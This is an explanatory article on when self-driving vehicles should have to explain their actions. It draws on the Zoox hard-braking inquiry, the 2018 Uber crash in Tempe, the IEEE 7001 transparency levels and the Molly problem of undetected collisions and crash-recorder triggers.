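# When self-driving vehicles should have to explain themselves: at audits, after accidents or on request

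## What an explanation from a self-driving vehicle is, and when it can be asked for

A self-driving vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving while the system is on. Driver assistance, by contrast, steers and brakes while a human driver remains responsible for watching the road. A police officer or a court can ask a human driver why she braked, but when an ADS was driving, the operator usually has to produce the answer by other means. The operator is the company that runs the fleet, and it often developed the system too. Regulators can require an explanation at an audit (before the vehicles enter service or while they are running), after an accident, or on request from a regulator, court, passenger or injured person, whether or not there was a crash.

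When a self-driving car brakes hard, people behind it may not be able to see why. On 24 April 2024, a motorcyclist in Las Vegas ran into the back of a car run by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, after it braked hard with a safety driver aboard. The motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In a chronology for the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Zoox said the software had braked "unnecessarily hard for an adjacent bicyclist".

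A passenger in such a car wants to hear soon, in one sentence, why it did that and whether it will do it again. Professionals want more detail, and what they want depends on their role. Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, define an accident investigator as someone who looks for the cause of a particular crash, and a system auditor as someone who inspects design processes and operations for compliance with the rules. The investigator needs the order of events: when the system first detected the bicyclist, where it predicted the bicyclist would go, whether it had registered the motorcycle at all, and how much braking it commanded. This one incident matters less to the auditor, who needs to know how often the fleet brakes this hard, whether the company foresaw the hazard, and how its software weighs a collision in front against one from behind.

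NHTSA opened an inquiry on 10 May 2024, after a second motorcycle had hit a Zoox car in San Francisco. The opening notice, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024), confirms that both cars were driving themselves. Zoox then supplied data on hard braking commanded by its automated driving system, with the events identified by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration. NHTSA's closing notice, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), counts four collisions, three of them with injuries. One of the four fell outside the compulsory crash-reporting rules, so a regulator relying on those reports alone would have counted three.

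Zoox discussed the Las Vegas crash with NHTSA within two days. The formal explanation came in a recall filing on 13 March 2025, more than ten months later and about four months after Zoox updated the software. The recall letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), gives two examples of what could set off the braking: a motorcyclist rapidly approaching from behind, or a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. A passenger could understand this explanation, but an investigator could not check it from the letter, which contains no data.

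### Recording, reconstructing and explaining

A log is a time-stamped record of what a vehicle sensed, computed and did. Cars also carry more limited recorders. An event data recorder (EDR) saves a few seconds of vehicle data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. It saves the data permanently only when it detects a trigger, such as a sudden change of speed. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when the automated system was in control, along with data about safety-related events. After the imagined crash, the EDR would show how sharply the car slowed and the DSSAD would show that the ADS was driving, but the bicyclist might not appear in either record.

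The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticises the simple event data recorders in driverless cars because their data showed investigators what went wrong but not why. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, had earlier proposed a flight recorder for robots that continuously records sensor data and relevant internal states. People must still reconstruct the explanation afterwards, using the logs and any other evidence they have to work out how particular inputs led to the action.

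*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation broadly, as information that someone presents intelligibly as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. This definition also covers reasons that did not cause the outcome. A faithful explanation names what really caused the action, so changing that cause would change the action.

Heat maps can misrepresent what a driving system used to reach its output. They colour the parts of a camera image that supposedly influenced a neural network's output, and engineers often add them to a finished driving system. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites earlier studies in which many such maps stayed the same after researchers had randomised the network's weights. In driving detectors, some maps highlighted road edges that the system had never used.

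Audits rely on a broader kind of account. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) likens the version in UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, to arguing a court case. The company's safety management system, its documented processes for finding, assessing and controlling risks, supports the safety case. UN News (2026) reported that new UN rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide technical regulation, adds in-service monitoring and reporting, the duty to track a system's performance on the road and report specified occurrences to the authorities. Documents like these explain a system in general, but not why a particular car braked at a particular moment.

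### What the account has to answer

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, asked what American law already demands when it makes people explain a decision, and whether a machine could supply the same. The group, made up of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, set aside general descriptions of the sort that tell someone how to bake a cake. An explanation, for them, describes how a decision-maker got from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion. They found little consistency in when the law asks for one and a good deal in what it expects to hear. The account should let an observer judge how far a given input influenced the result, which means answering at least one of these questions:

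- What were the main factors in the decision? Here, perhaps, a bicyclist alongside and a motorcycle closing from behind.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Without the bicyclist, would the car still have braked?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one? The car may have passed another bicyclist a minute earlier without slowing.

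The second question matters in the Las Vegas case. Zoox's chronology names the bicyclist as the cause of the braking, but the recall letter lists a fast-approaching motorcycle as another possible trigger, and there was one there too. An outsider with only these two documents cannot tell whether the motorcycle played a part.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues have a test for whether an explanation is faithful to the driving system. The driving system *f* responds to a recorded scene *x* with the action *f*(*x*). The explainer, which they treat as separate from the driving system, supplies a human-readable rule *e* that also predicts an action from the scene. The explanation is faithful around *x* if *e*(*x′*) = *f*(*x′*) both for the original scene and for scenes *x′* that differ from it slightly. For example, the rule might be "the car brakes hard when a bicyclist is within a metre". If an investigator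 replays the scene with the bicyclist two metres away, the rule predicts no hard braking. If the software still brakes hard, the rule has failed. If the scene also included a motorcycle, the next replay should remove it to check whether the car was braking for that instead.

Nobody has to read the source code to run this test, which weakens the objection that explanations give away trade secrets. A regulator could also use the test to measure how often an explainer matches the system, and could require explanations in a set share of cases or only in certain situations. The system could then use more complicated logic in the rest.

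A term like "a bicyclist within a metre" is difficult to use because the system's input consists of camera, radar and laser readings, which someone has to translate into things people have names for. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think this is manageable if the law specifies the terms beforehand, because developers can then train the system on examples of them. Litigation, however, usually settles the relevant terms afterwards. Changing only one thing in a scene is also difficult. If the bicyclist is moved, the scene has to look right to every sensor, shadows included, or the replay will test the software on a scene that could not occur.

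In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) doubt that the popular tools produce the right kind of answer. They drew 19 criteria from four safety standards and guidance documents, spread them over seven stages of a system's life, and scored six families of explanation method against them. They read the standards as requiring causes, with root causes kept apart from symptoms, both for finding hazards in advance and for investigating incidents. SHAP, the method researchers use most, instead ranks inputs by how much each contributed to the output. In one trial, the researchers altered the brightness of the images as a car approached a stop signal, and its planned path went off course by 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the factors.

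The causal model they prefer also did poorly on that example, identifying a symptom further down the chain. When they had software try to infer the root cause from such downstream signals, it was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% it would have scored by always guessing the most common cause. They all work for NVIDIA, did the scoring themselves, and concede that a looser reading of "cause" in the standards would favour causal methods less. The failed diagnosis doesn't depend on that reading, though, and is the more worrying result for anyone who expects software to reconstruct a crash unaided.

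### When somebody owes one

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue against demanding an explanation for every decision, mainly because explanations take time and effort. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so hospitals ask this of new doctors but not of experienced ones. The paper draws on law and custom to identify three conditions that must be met before a decision-maker owes an explanation. The decision must have affected someone else. There must be some value in knowing whether it was a mistake, typically because someone could then compensate the victim or decide better next time. And there must be some reason to suspect a mistake.

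The conditions trade off against each other. A serious injury lowers the amount of suspicion needed, and strong suspicion can justify questions about a minor harm. Suspicion can come from a bad input, from an outcome that makes no sense (the group's example is an autonomous vehicle that veers off an empty road), or from distrust of a decision-maker with the power and incentive to serve itself at others' expense. Because of such distrust, society may want company boards to explain themselves publicly and in advance, even when nothing looks wrong.

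For vehicles, that last ground comes closest to justifying audits, since an operator gains from putting cars on the road early while strangers bear part of the risk. The ground of a senseless outcome supports asking for an explanation after a crash or a near miss. A passenger who is merely curious has the weakest claim because the answer has few consequences, although the group notes that a decision-maker may volunteer an explanation to build trust.

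Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with two alternatives, statistics and mathematical proof. Proof is the best of the three where it is available, as it is for encryption, but it requires stating both the problem and the solution completely in formal terms, which cannot be done for city traffic. Statistics can show that an automatic landing system has fewer incidents than human pilots without explaining individual landings. However, they require a clear measure of success and some willingness to wait for bad outcomes to count, and they cannot be used to assign blame for a particular decision. Explanation suits problems that nobody has fully specified, where the inputs may be wrong. It requires engineering work, which is hardest on small companies, and sometimes reduces accuracy, if a developer passes over a better system because its reasons are too complicated to state.

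NHTSA used two of these on Zoox. The recall named causes, and the agency closed the file partly on data showing that the hard-braking incidents had been resolved after the software update. An auditor would want those figures, but they would not explain the injured motorcyclist's own crash. He might not need to know, because under American product liability law, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, a person hurt by a poor design can recover damages without anyone asking how the designers chose it.

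### Why the log comes first

People can usually explain their decisions without having prepared to do so. A doctor who gave no reasons at the time of a diagnosis can still give them when the patient sues. *NARRATE* (2026), a study of 35 drivers in Brisbane, relied on this ability. The drivers explained some manoeuvres at the wheel. When an answer lacked detail, the researchers played them a 15-second clip afterwards and asked what they had done, why, what they had perceived and what could have happened otherwise. The clip must have helped, but the drivers didn't need any preparation beforehand to have reasons. Such reasons can be unreliable, however. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call people "notoriously inaccurate" when they account for their decisions after the event, and social pressure distorts the answers further.

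Unlike a person, an ADS can store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly, and engineers can run the same decision again. It can do this only if someone designed it to, and there are good reasons not to, since deleting data saves space and protects privacy. Society can decide whether a person's explanation is worth the effort when somebody asks for it, but most of the work needed for a machine's explanation, in engineering and storage, comes before anyone knows whether there will be a victim or a suspicion. The three conditions can therefore help decide when to ask for an explanation, but not when to record the data it requires.

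A regulator who wants explanations only after accidents must still have every vehicle record every trip, at least in memory that it keeps overwriting, because nobody knows which trip will end in a crash. Explanations on request require vehicles to keep more data, since a passenger may ask about a jolt too mild to trigger a saved recording. The UK's National Physical Laboratory, whose advice Omeiza and Kunze quote, wanted key data stored from the run-up to an accident until after it, so that automated decision-making systems could be questioned after an incident. If the data are missing, courts can draw inferences against the party that should have had them or hold it liable for unreasonable record-keeping, but neither remedy recovers the reason for the vehicle's actions.

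### The levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE, the engineers' professional association, has tried to create a scale for how much to store. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe its draft transparency standard, which sets separate levels from 0 to 5 for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For investigators, each level includes the ones below it. The middle column gives the draft's requirements as the paper abbreviates them for robots, and the last column applies them to the braking car.

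| Level | What the draft requires | What an investigator of the braking car would gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Witnesses and wreckage |
| 1 | A device that records and plays back the scene before and during the accident | A view of the bicyclist and the motorcycle |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the machinery | When the sensors picked up the bicyclist, and how much braking the system commanded |
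| 3 | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, plus high-level decisions | The entry "emergency stop" |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | "Predicted that the bicyclist would enter the lane" |
| 5 | Tools from the designers for visualising the log | A way to read all this without the operator's engineers |

An ordinary EDR supplies only part of level 2. Moving from level 3 to level 4 means going from recording to explaining, which Winfield and colleagues note requires access to internal processes that a robot's control system does not normally expose. *DriveMCP* (2026), a driver-assistance design that its developers tested in simulation, illustrates what a log of these processes can contain: the events detected, the passages of traffic rules retrieved, the intermediate outputs, the explanation given, and how the system chose its final advice.

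The drafters disagreed about whether a bare log is enough. Adding context makes the data usable, but the result is the system's own interpretation of events, which can introduce errors or bias. This concern applies to level 4 entries. The level 2 sensor record offers some protection, because an investigator who also has the right version of the software can replay the scene and check whether the logged reason passes Doshi-Velez and colleagues' test. A regulator who required the reasons but let the operator discard the inputs could not check the reasons this way.

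Winfield and colleagues leave the choice of level to a risk assessment. In their worked example, a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals needs only level 3 because it has few behaviours and does not learn. Neither reason applies to a self-driving car. Yet a system can comply with the draft by reaching only level 1 for a single group, which a user manual would satisfy. Winfield and colleagues warn that simply claiming compliance would mislead.

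IEEE (2022) published the finished standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022 and lists it as active. According to IEEE's summary, its scope explicitly includes vehicles with automated driving systems. The standard defines testable levels but doesn't advise designers on how to reach them, and it allows for later standards on particular kinds of machine, such as autonomous vehicles.

For users, level 1 of the draft is a manual and level 2 is an interactive version of it. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", in speech or on a screen, and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if...?". The draft does not define level 5. A designer may offer any of these without the others. A passenger whose car has just braked would ask the level 3 question, and researchers have tested in experiments whether hearing the answer helps passengers. The level 4 question doesn't require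 an incident, so an auditor or a passenger could ask it.

Both functions were beyond the state of the art in robotics when Winfield and colleagues wrote. Five years later, *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviewed systems meant to explain themselves, using its own 0-to-5 scale. None of the systems that had been built got past level 2, where a system recognises that its behaviour needs explaining and offers an explanation unprompted. At level 3, a system starts to fit the explanation to the person who asked.

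## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: an explanation rebuilt from detailed logs

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot without a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own experimental automated driving system (ADS), and it had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. At the wheel sat a safety driver whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

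The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, spent 20 months working out why the crash happened. The NTSB looks for the probable causes of transport accidents and recommends changes, but it does not assign blame. Federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were parties to this inquiry. The three members of the group that examined the driving system were an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a senior adviser from Volvo.

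### The last six seconds

Uber gave the investigators data on the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had registered. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* contains the timeline they built from this material, and the final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), adds more exact speeds. Radar made the first detection, and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, made the later ones. The system labeled an object "other" when it could not identify it.

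| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Detected her for the first time |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still | Treated her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | Treated her as a new object |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Carried on |
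| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between standing still and the left lane | Carried on |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Treated her as a new object |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Carried on |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way | Planned to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Recognised a hazard and began a one-second braking delay |
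| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Disengaged as the driver took the wheel |
| 0 | – | – | – | Impact |

The system predicted an object's path from a goal, which it assigned based on the object's label, and the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). An object labelled as a vehicle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of continuing along that lane. The system gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using the positions recorded under the old label.

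Those positions matter when someone is walking across a road, because a single position gives no direction, but several in a row would have shown Herzberg moving towards the car's lane. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions in its prediction. If the new label lasted, the system relied on the goal assigned to that label. These goals were wrong for Herzberg, because the system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would continue along it. The predictions therefore alternated between an object standing still and one travelling alongside the car, and neither called for braking.

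Even if the system had labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, which it never did, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It was not designed to assign a goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

Uber called the braking delay "action suppression" and had added it because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system could check the hazard and look for another path, or the driver could take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. The delay applied to emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. After the delay, the car would brake up to those limits if that would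 avoid the collision. Otherwise, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact.

The delay in braking probably mattered less than the late recognition of the hazard. The system limited jerk to 5 m/s³, so deceleration could rise by only 5 m/s² each second. By rough arithmetic, the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph if it had started braking immediately, compared with the actual 39 mph. If the system had recognised the hazard two seconds sooner, the car could have stopped within the same limits.

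### The cause the NTSB named

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, rather than the software, as the probable cause, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the driving system's status. But the tablet's log recorded no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and records from a video service showed that her account had been streaming a television show. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

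The board listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

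In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors consultant Marc Green argues that the NTSB was right to stress that anyone would lose vigilance after so many routine trips round the same route. He finds it inexplicable that the board then made the driver the probable cause and Uber only a contributor. An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash, and so, according to Uber's own simulation, would later software. The driver's inattention and the software therefore both count as causes, and choosing the main one requires a further judgement about who should have prevented the crash. The ranking matters less because the NTSB doesn't assign liability, and it addressed its six recommendations to public authorities, their association and Uber.

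### What thinner records would have shown

Uber's logs were unusually detailed. The IEEE draft's levels for accident investigators, described in the previous section, provide a way to estimate what the NTSB could not have learned from less detailed logs.

At level 1, investigators would have had video of the scene. In the dashboard footage, Herzberg becomes visible about two seconds before impact, shoes first. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* called this "a seemingly impossible situation for a driver". NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than the camera had captured. In a police test, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. Anyone relying on the video would probably have concluded, wrongly, that nobody could have avoided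 her. The camera inside the car would have shown that the driver was distracted, but neither video could explain what the software did.

Level 2 adds sensor inputs and the commands sent to the machinery. Investigators would have learned that radar detected something 5.6 seconds before impact and that the car then did almost nothing, so the fault had to lie somewhere between the sensors and the brakes. But the car began to slow slightly before it recognised any hazard, because it had planned a right turn at the next intersection. Without a record of that plan, investigators could have mistaken the slowing for the start of a reaction to Herzberg.

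The NTSB had been in a similar position after a 2016 crash in Florida, when a Tesla using driver assistance hit a truck, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes an NTSB staff member who said the data showed that the car had not detected the truck, but "was not sufficient to let us know why".

At level 3, the log also records high-level decisions. It would have shown the planned turn, the plan to steer around Herzberg, the declared emergency, the one-second delay and the late slowdown. This would have cleared up the confusion about the slowing, but it would also have made the delay look like the obvious cause. A company that fixed only the delay would have left its cars still unable to predict where someone like Herzberg was going.

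The labels and predicted paths belong to level 4, which covers reasons. Investigators needed them to see why the system had left Herzberg out of its plans for more than four seconds after detecting her. They also needed a description of the design, because a list of changing labels doesn't show what the software does with old positions when a label changes. The playback Uber supplied is the kind of help the draft calls for at level 5.

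Uber also came close to testing this explanation when it ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. That version kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer delayed braking. Uber reported that it correctly classified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The result shows that the changes together would have prevented the crash, but not how much the lost history contributed. A more informative test would have changed only the rule about tracking history in the old software, but neither NTSB report describes such a test.

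### What an audit could have found beforehand

Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the final report. Much of the evidence supports him, because an auditor could have found several of the causes in Uber's documents and practices before anyone was hurt.

Uber deliberately designed the one-second braking delay and specified its length and thresholds. An auditor who read about it could have asked what would happen during that second if the driver was looking away.

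The software's treatment of pedestrians was also a design choice, and it conflicted with what Uber taught its staff. Uber's training course prepared drivers for people crossing away from crosswalks, partly by using motorised dummies on a closed track, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met such people. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a system safety mailing list, PBL argues that any hazard identification process would have caught the unsuitable object categories.

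Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory systems for collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. With the factory braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, worked out the braking priorities with Volvo and left the factory systems on.

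Uber's oversight of its drivers had weakened the autumn before the crash. It had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events, but cut this to one in September and October 2017. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the footage, and could not document how often it did. In the checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy and dismissed nine of them. It had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

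Any one of these choices might have passed an audit. The NTSB thought that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre could be reasonable in an experimental system. The choices were dangerous together because the delay relied on a driver who was alone, unsupervised and without an alert, and Uber had disabled the factory automatic braking that might have compensated if she failed to react. An auditor working through a checklist could miss this combination, but a safety case should expose it because it has to cover the whole system, including what happens when the driver fails.

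The crash data exposed a danger that was harder to find on paper. The rule about discarding tracking history when a label changed was also a design choice, and an auditor could have read it in a specification, but it does little harm while labels stay the same. To see the danger, the auditor would also have had to know that the system would keep reclassifying a person wheeling a bicycle at night. A track test might have revealed this. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, later replicated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, although it tested a standard Volvo. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

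Nobody reading the paperwork would have singled out this driver either. She had no disciplinary record, had won a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, and had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The crash statistics would not have caused much alarm. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its cars driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The fleet had covered this route about 50,000 times.

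An audit also needs someone with the authority to demand it. Arizona required no application to test an automated car with a person inside, and Uber submitted none. NHTSA encouraged companies to write safety self-assessments, but it neither required them nor published any evaluation of them. The NTSB recommended changing both:

- NHTSA should make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them, including whether companies monitor their drivers adequately.
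- Arizona should require applications that explain how a company will manage crash risk and inattentive drivers, and have experts review them before it grants a permit.
- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators should encourage other states to do the same.
- Uber should finish setting up its safety management system.

In Pennsylvania, all six companies that applied to test had to supply more documents or clarify their answers before they got a permit, which is some evidence that a review can draw out explanations. The recommendations cover testing, whereas the newer UN rules extend audits to vehicles that manufacturers want to sell.

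### What the explanation depended on

KJZZ (2018), a local radio station, covered the first official account, the NTSB's preliminary report, on 24 May, about two months after the crash. According to that report, the system first detected the victim six seconds before impact, determined that emergency braking was needed at 1.3 seconds, and was not designed to alert the driver. The later reports corrected the times to 5.6 and 1.2 seconds and included the alert a fifth of a second before impact. Raj Rajkumar, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the station that the software seemed to have predicted the collision too late. He was right, and the later reports explained why.

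The board adopted its final report on 19 November 2019. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, made its changes and resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph, without having to wait for the report. The wait mattered more to everyone else because other companies could still test in Arizona under the same rules that had applied to Uber.

The NTSB could check only part of what Uber gave it. The Volvo's factory recorders held 8 to 15 seconds of data from around the impact, and investigators confirmed that speeds and other movements matched Uber's figures. The recorders did not hold the labels and predicted paths, which are central to the explanation. Those came from Uber's system, and a group that included an Uber executive viewed them using Uber's playback. Neither report gives any sign that Uber altered them, and the resulting explanation is unflattering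 to the company. Still, after the Tesla crash, where a Tesla engineer helped the NTSB extract the data, Issues in Science and Technology had argued that investigators should not have to rely on a company's goodwill. The account was not tested in a trial of the company either. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and it quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as Streetsblog USA (2019) reported.

Uber recorded so much because it was developing the system. Its engineers regularly reviewed footage from the car's 11 cameras to improve the software. The data Uber handed over covered preparations in the garage and about 39 minutes on public roads. An ordinary car keeps far less. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that many collisions with pedestrians leave no stored data because no airbag deploys. The Volvo's airbags did not deploy in Tempe. The car's threshold for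 a sudden deceleration was a loss of 7 mph in one second, and it lost about 2 mph in the 0.7 seconds after hitting Herzberg.

Omeiza and colleagues note that the NTSB called for better recording requirements for automated driving after a Tesla crash in 2018. If investigators in Tempe had had only the car's factory recorders, they would have known how fast it was going and when it braked, but not that it had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before it hit her.

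## The Molly problem: what a vehicle must record, and whether to record all the time

The test car in Tempe had a safety driver and had recorded the whole trip. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, has published a thought experiment in which a self-driving car with nobody in it hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone. There are no eyewitnesses. What should happen next?

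The Autonomous Drivers Alliance, founded by Bryn Balcombe, and the Technical University of Munich devised the Molly problem as a counterpoint to the trolley problem, which asks whom a vehicle should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Balcombe also chaired the ITU's focus group on AI for driving, which used Molly's case to work out what a car should record. The group's report on ethics and law, ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), draws a parallel between Molly's case and Elaine Herzberg's death, suggesting that Uber's safety driver might not have noticed the impact if it had been lighter.

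If a car with no one inside doesn't detect a collision, it will drive on, and its recorder may overwrite the evidence within seconds. So the car has to either detect the collision or keep its data even when it has detected nothing.

### What people want the car to record

Two Munich researchers, Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl, set up a public survey on the Molly problem with Balcombe's alliance and circulated it before a conference panel in 2020. ITU's *Self-driving cars* gives 300 responses at the time of the event. Balcombe (2022), in *AGI Road Safety*, presented these results:

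| What the car should be able to do | Respondents who expect it (percent) |
|---|---|
| Be aware of the collision | 97 |
| Warn other road users of the hazard | 97 |
| Stop at the site | 94 |
| Alert the emergency services | 94 |
| Recall the time and the location | 99 for each |
| Recall its speed at the collision | 98 |
| Recall when it identified the risk of a collision | 93 |
| Recall whether it detected Molly, and when | 96 for each |
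| Recall whether it detected her as a human | 91 |
| Recall whether it took action to avoid or soften the collision | 98 |
| Recall near misses in similar detail | 88 |

Seventy-three percent of respondents would ban driving software that lacked this ability, 12 percent would not, and the rest were unsure. People who volunteer for a survey like this probably care about the subject more than most, and they did not have to pay for the recording. Still, they asked for much more than speed and braking, including whether the software classified Molly as a human. Investigators needed that kind of entry in Tempe, where the system kept changing its label for Herzberg.

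In a separate study, *Automated vehicles and the morality of post-collision behavior* (2021), Krügel, Uhl and Balcombe asked whether people care how a car behaves after a crash even when it makes no difference to the victim. They considered three behaviors based on human drivers' duties under the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic: stopping, calling the police and recording the scene. Participants judged crash scenarios and said what they thought automated vehicles would do, what they ought to do, and how much they themselves would pay for the equipment.

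According to the ITU report, participants judged an accident significantly worse morally if the car could not stop, record and report it. In Balcombe's account, people split 61 to 39 in favour of the action that did the greatest good when only the crash's outcome was at stake. The split became 49 to 51 when the choice was between a hit and run and a car that stopped, recorded and reported. Most participants also believed that automated vehicles would do all three, although no rule fully required it at the time.

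They preferred cars with this equipment, but were much less willing to pay for it than that preference would suggest. The ITU report treats this gap as a hint that the market alone may not supply the equipment. The gap is weak evidence, because people often prefer a feature without wanting to pay extra for it. A better reason to doubt the market is that the record mainly helps Molly and her family, who are not buying the car.

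According to the report, these preferences also have an odd consequence. If a car cannot detect every collision, its software would have to count the risk of an undetected collision against a manoeuvre. Faced with two dangerous paths, the car might then choose the one on which it would detect hitting somebody. Better detection avoids this problem.

The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) asked a related question in a more representative survey. Of the 2,228 US adults it surveyed in January, 89 percent wanted companies to be required to tell regulators about collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety, but companies can report only the incidents they know about.

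### How a triggered recorder works, and what it misses

An event data recorder (EDR) keeps the last few seconds of data in temporary memory, called a rolling buffer, and continually replaces the oldest readings with new ones. It copies the buffer into permanent memory only if a trigger condition occurs, and then adds data from the crash itself. After a severe crash, typically one in which an airbag deploys, it locks the file so that later events cannot overwrite it.

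The American rule for these recorders, Part 563 of the federal code on transportation, sets the trigger at a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or an airbag deployment. This works for collisions with other cars and with walls, but a pedestrian is too light to change a car's speed that much. Suppose a 2,000 kg car travelling at 40 km/h hits Molly, who weighs 25 kg, and carries her along with it. By conservation of momentum, the car loses 40 × 25 / 2,025, or about 0.5 km/h. Emergency braking at 1 g takes off another 5.3 km/h in the same 150 milliseconds. The total is less than 6 km/h, so the recorder saves nothing. With a 75 kg adult, it would still be under 7 km/h.

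Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, give the same warning and extend it to cyclists. They work at TRL, a British transport research company that has investigated collisions for decades. The UN's rule for EDRs adds a recording trigger for cars with a bonnet or other device that deploys to protect pedestrians, but does not require cars to have such a device.

By the same arithmetic, neither hard braking that just avoids Molly nor a crash that the car causes without touching anyone would trigger the recorder. If a self-driving car pulls out and a cyclist swerves into a parked van, the car's own speed may hardly change.

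A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) can also respond to what the automated driving system (ADS) detects, including a collision. This covers more events, but the recorder then depends on the software under investigation. If the software never detected Molly and the impact was too light for the accelerometers to register, both triggers fail.

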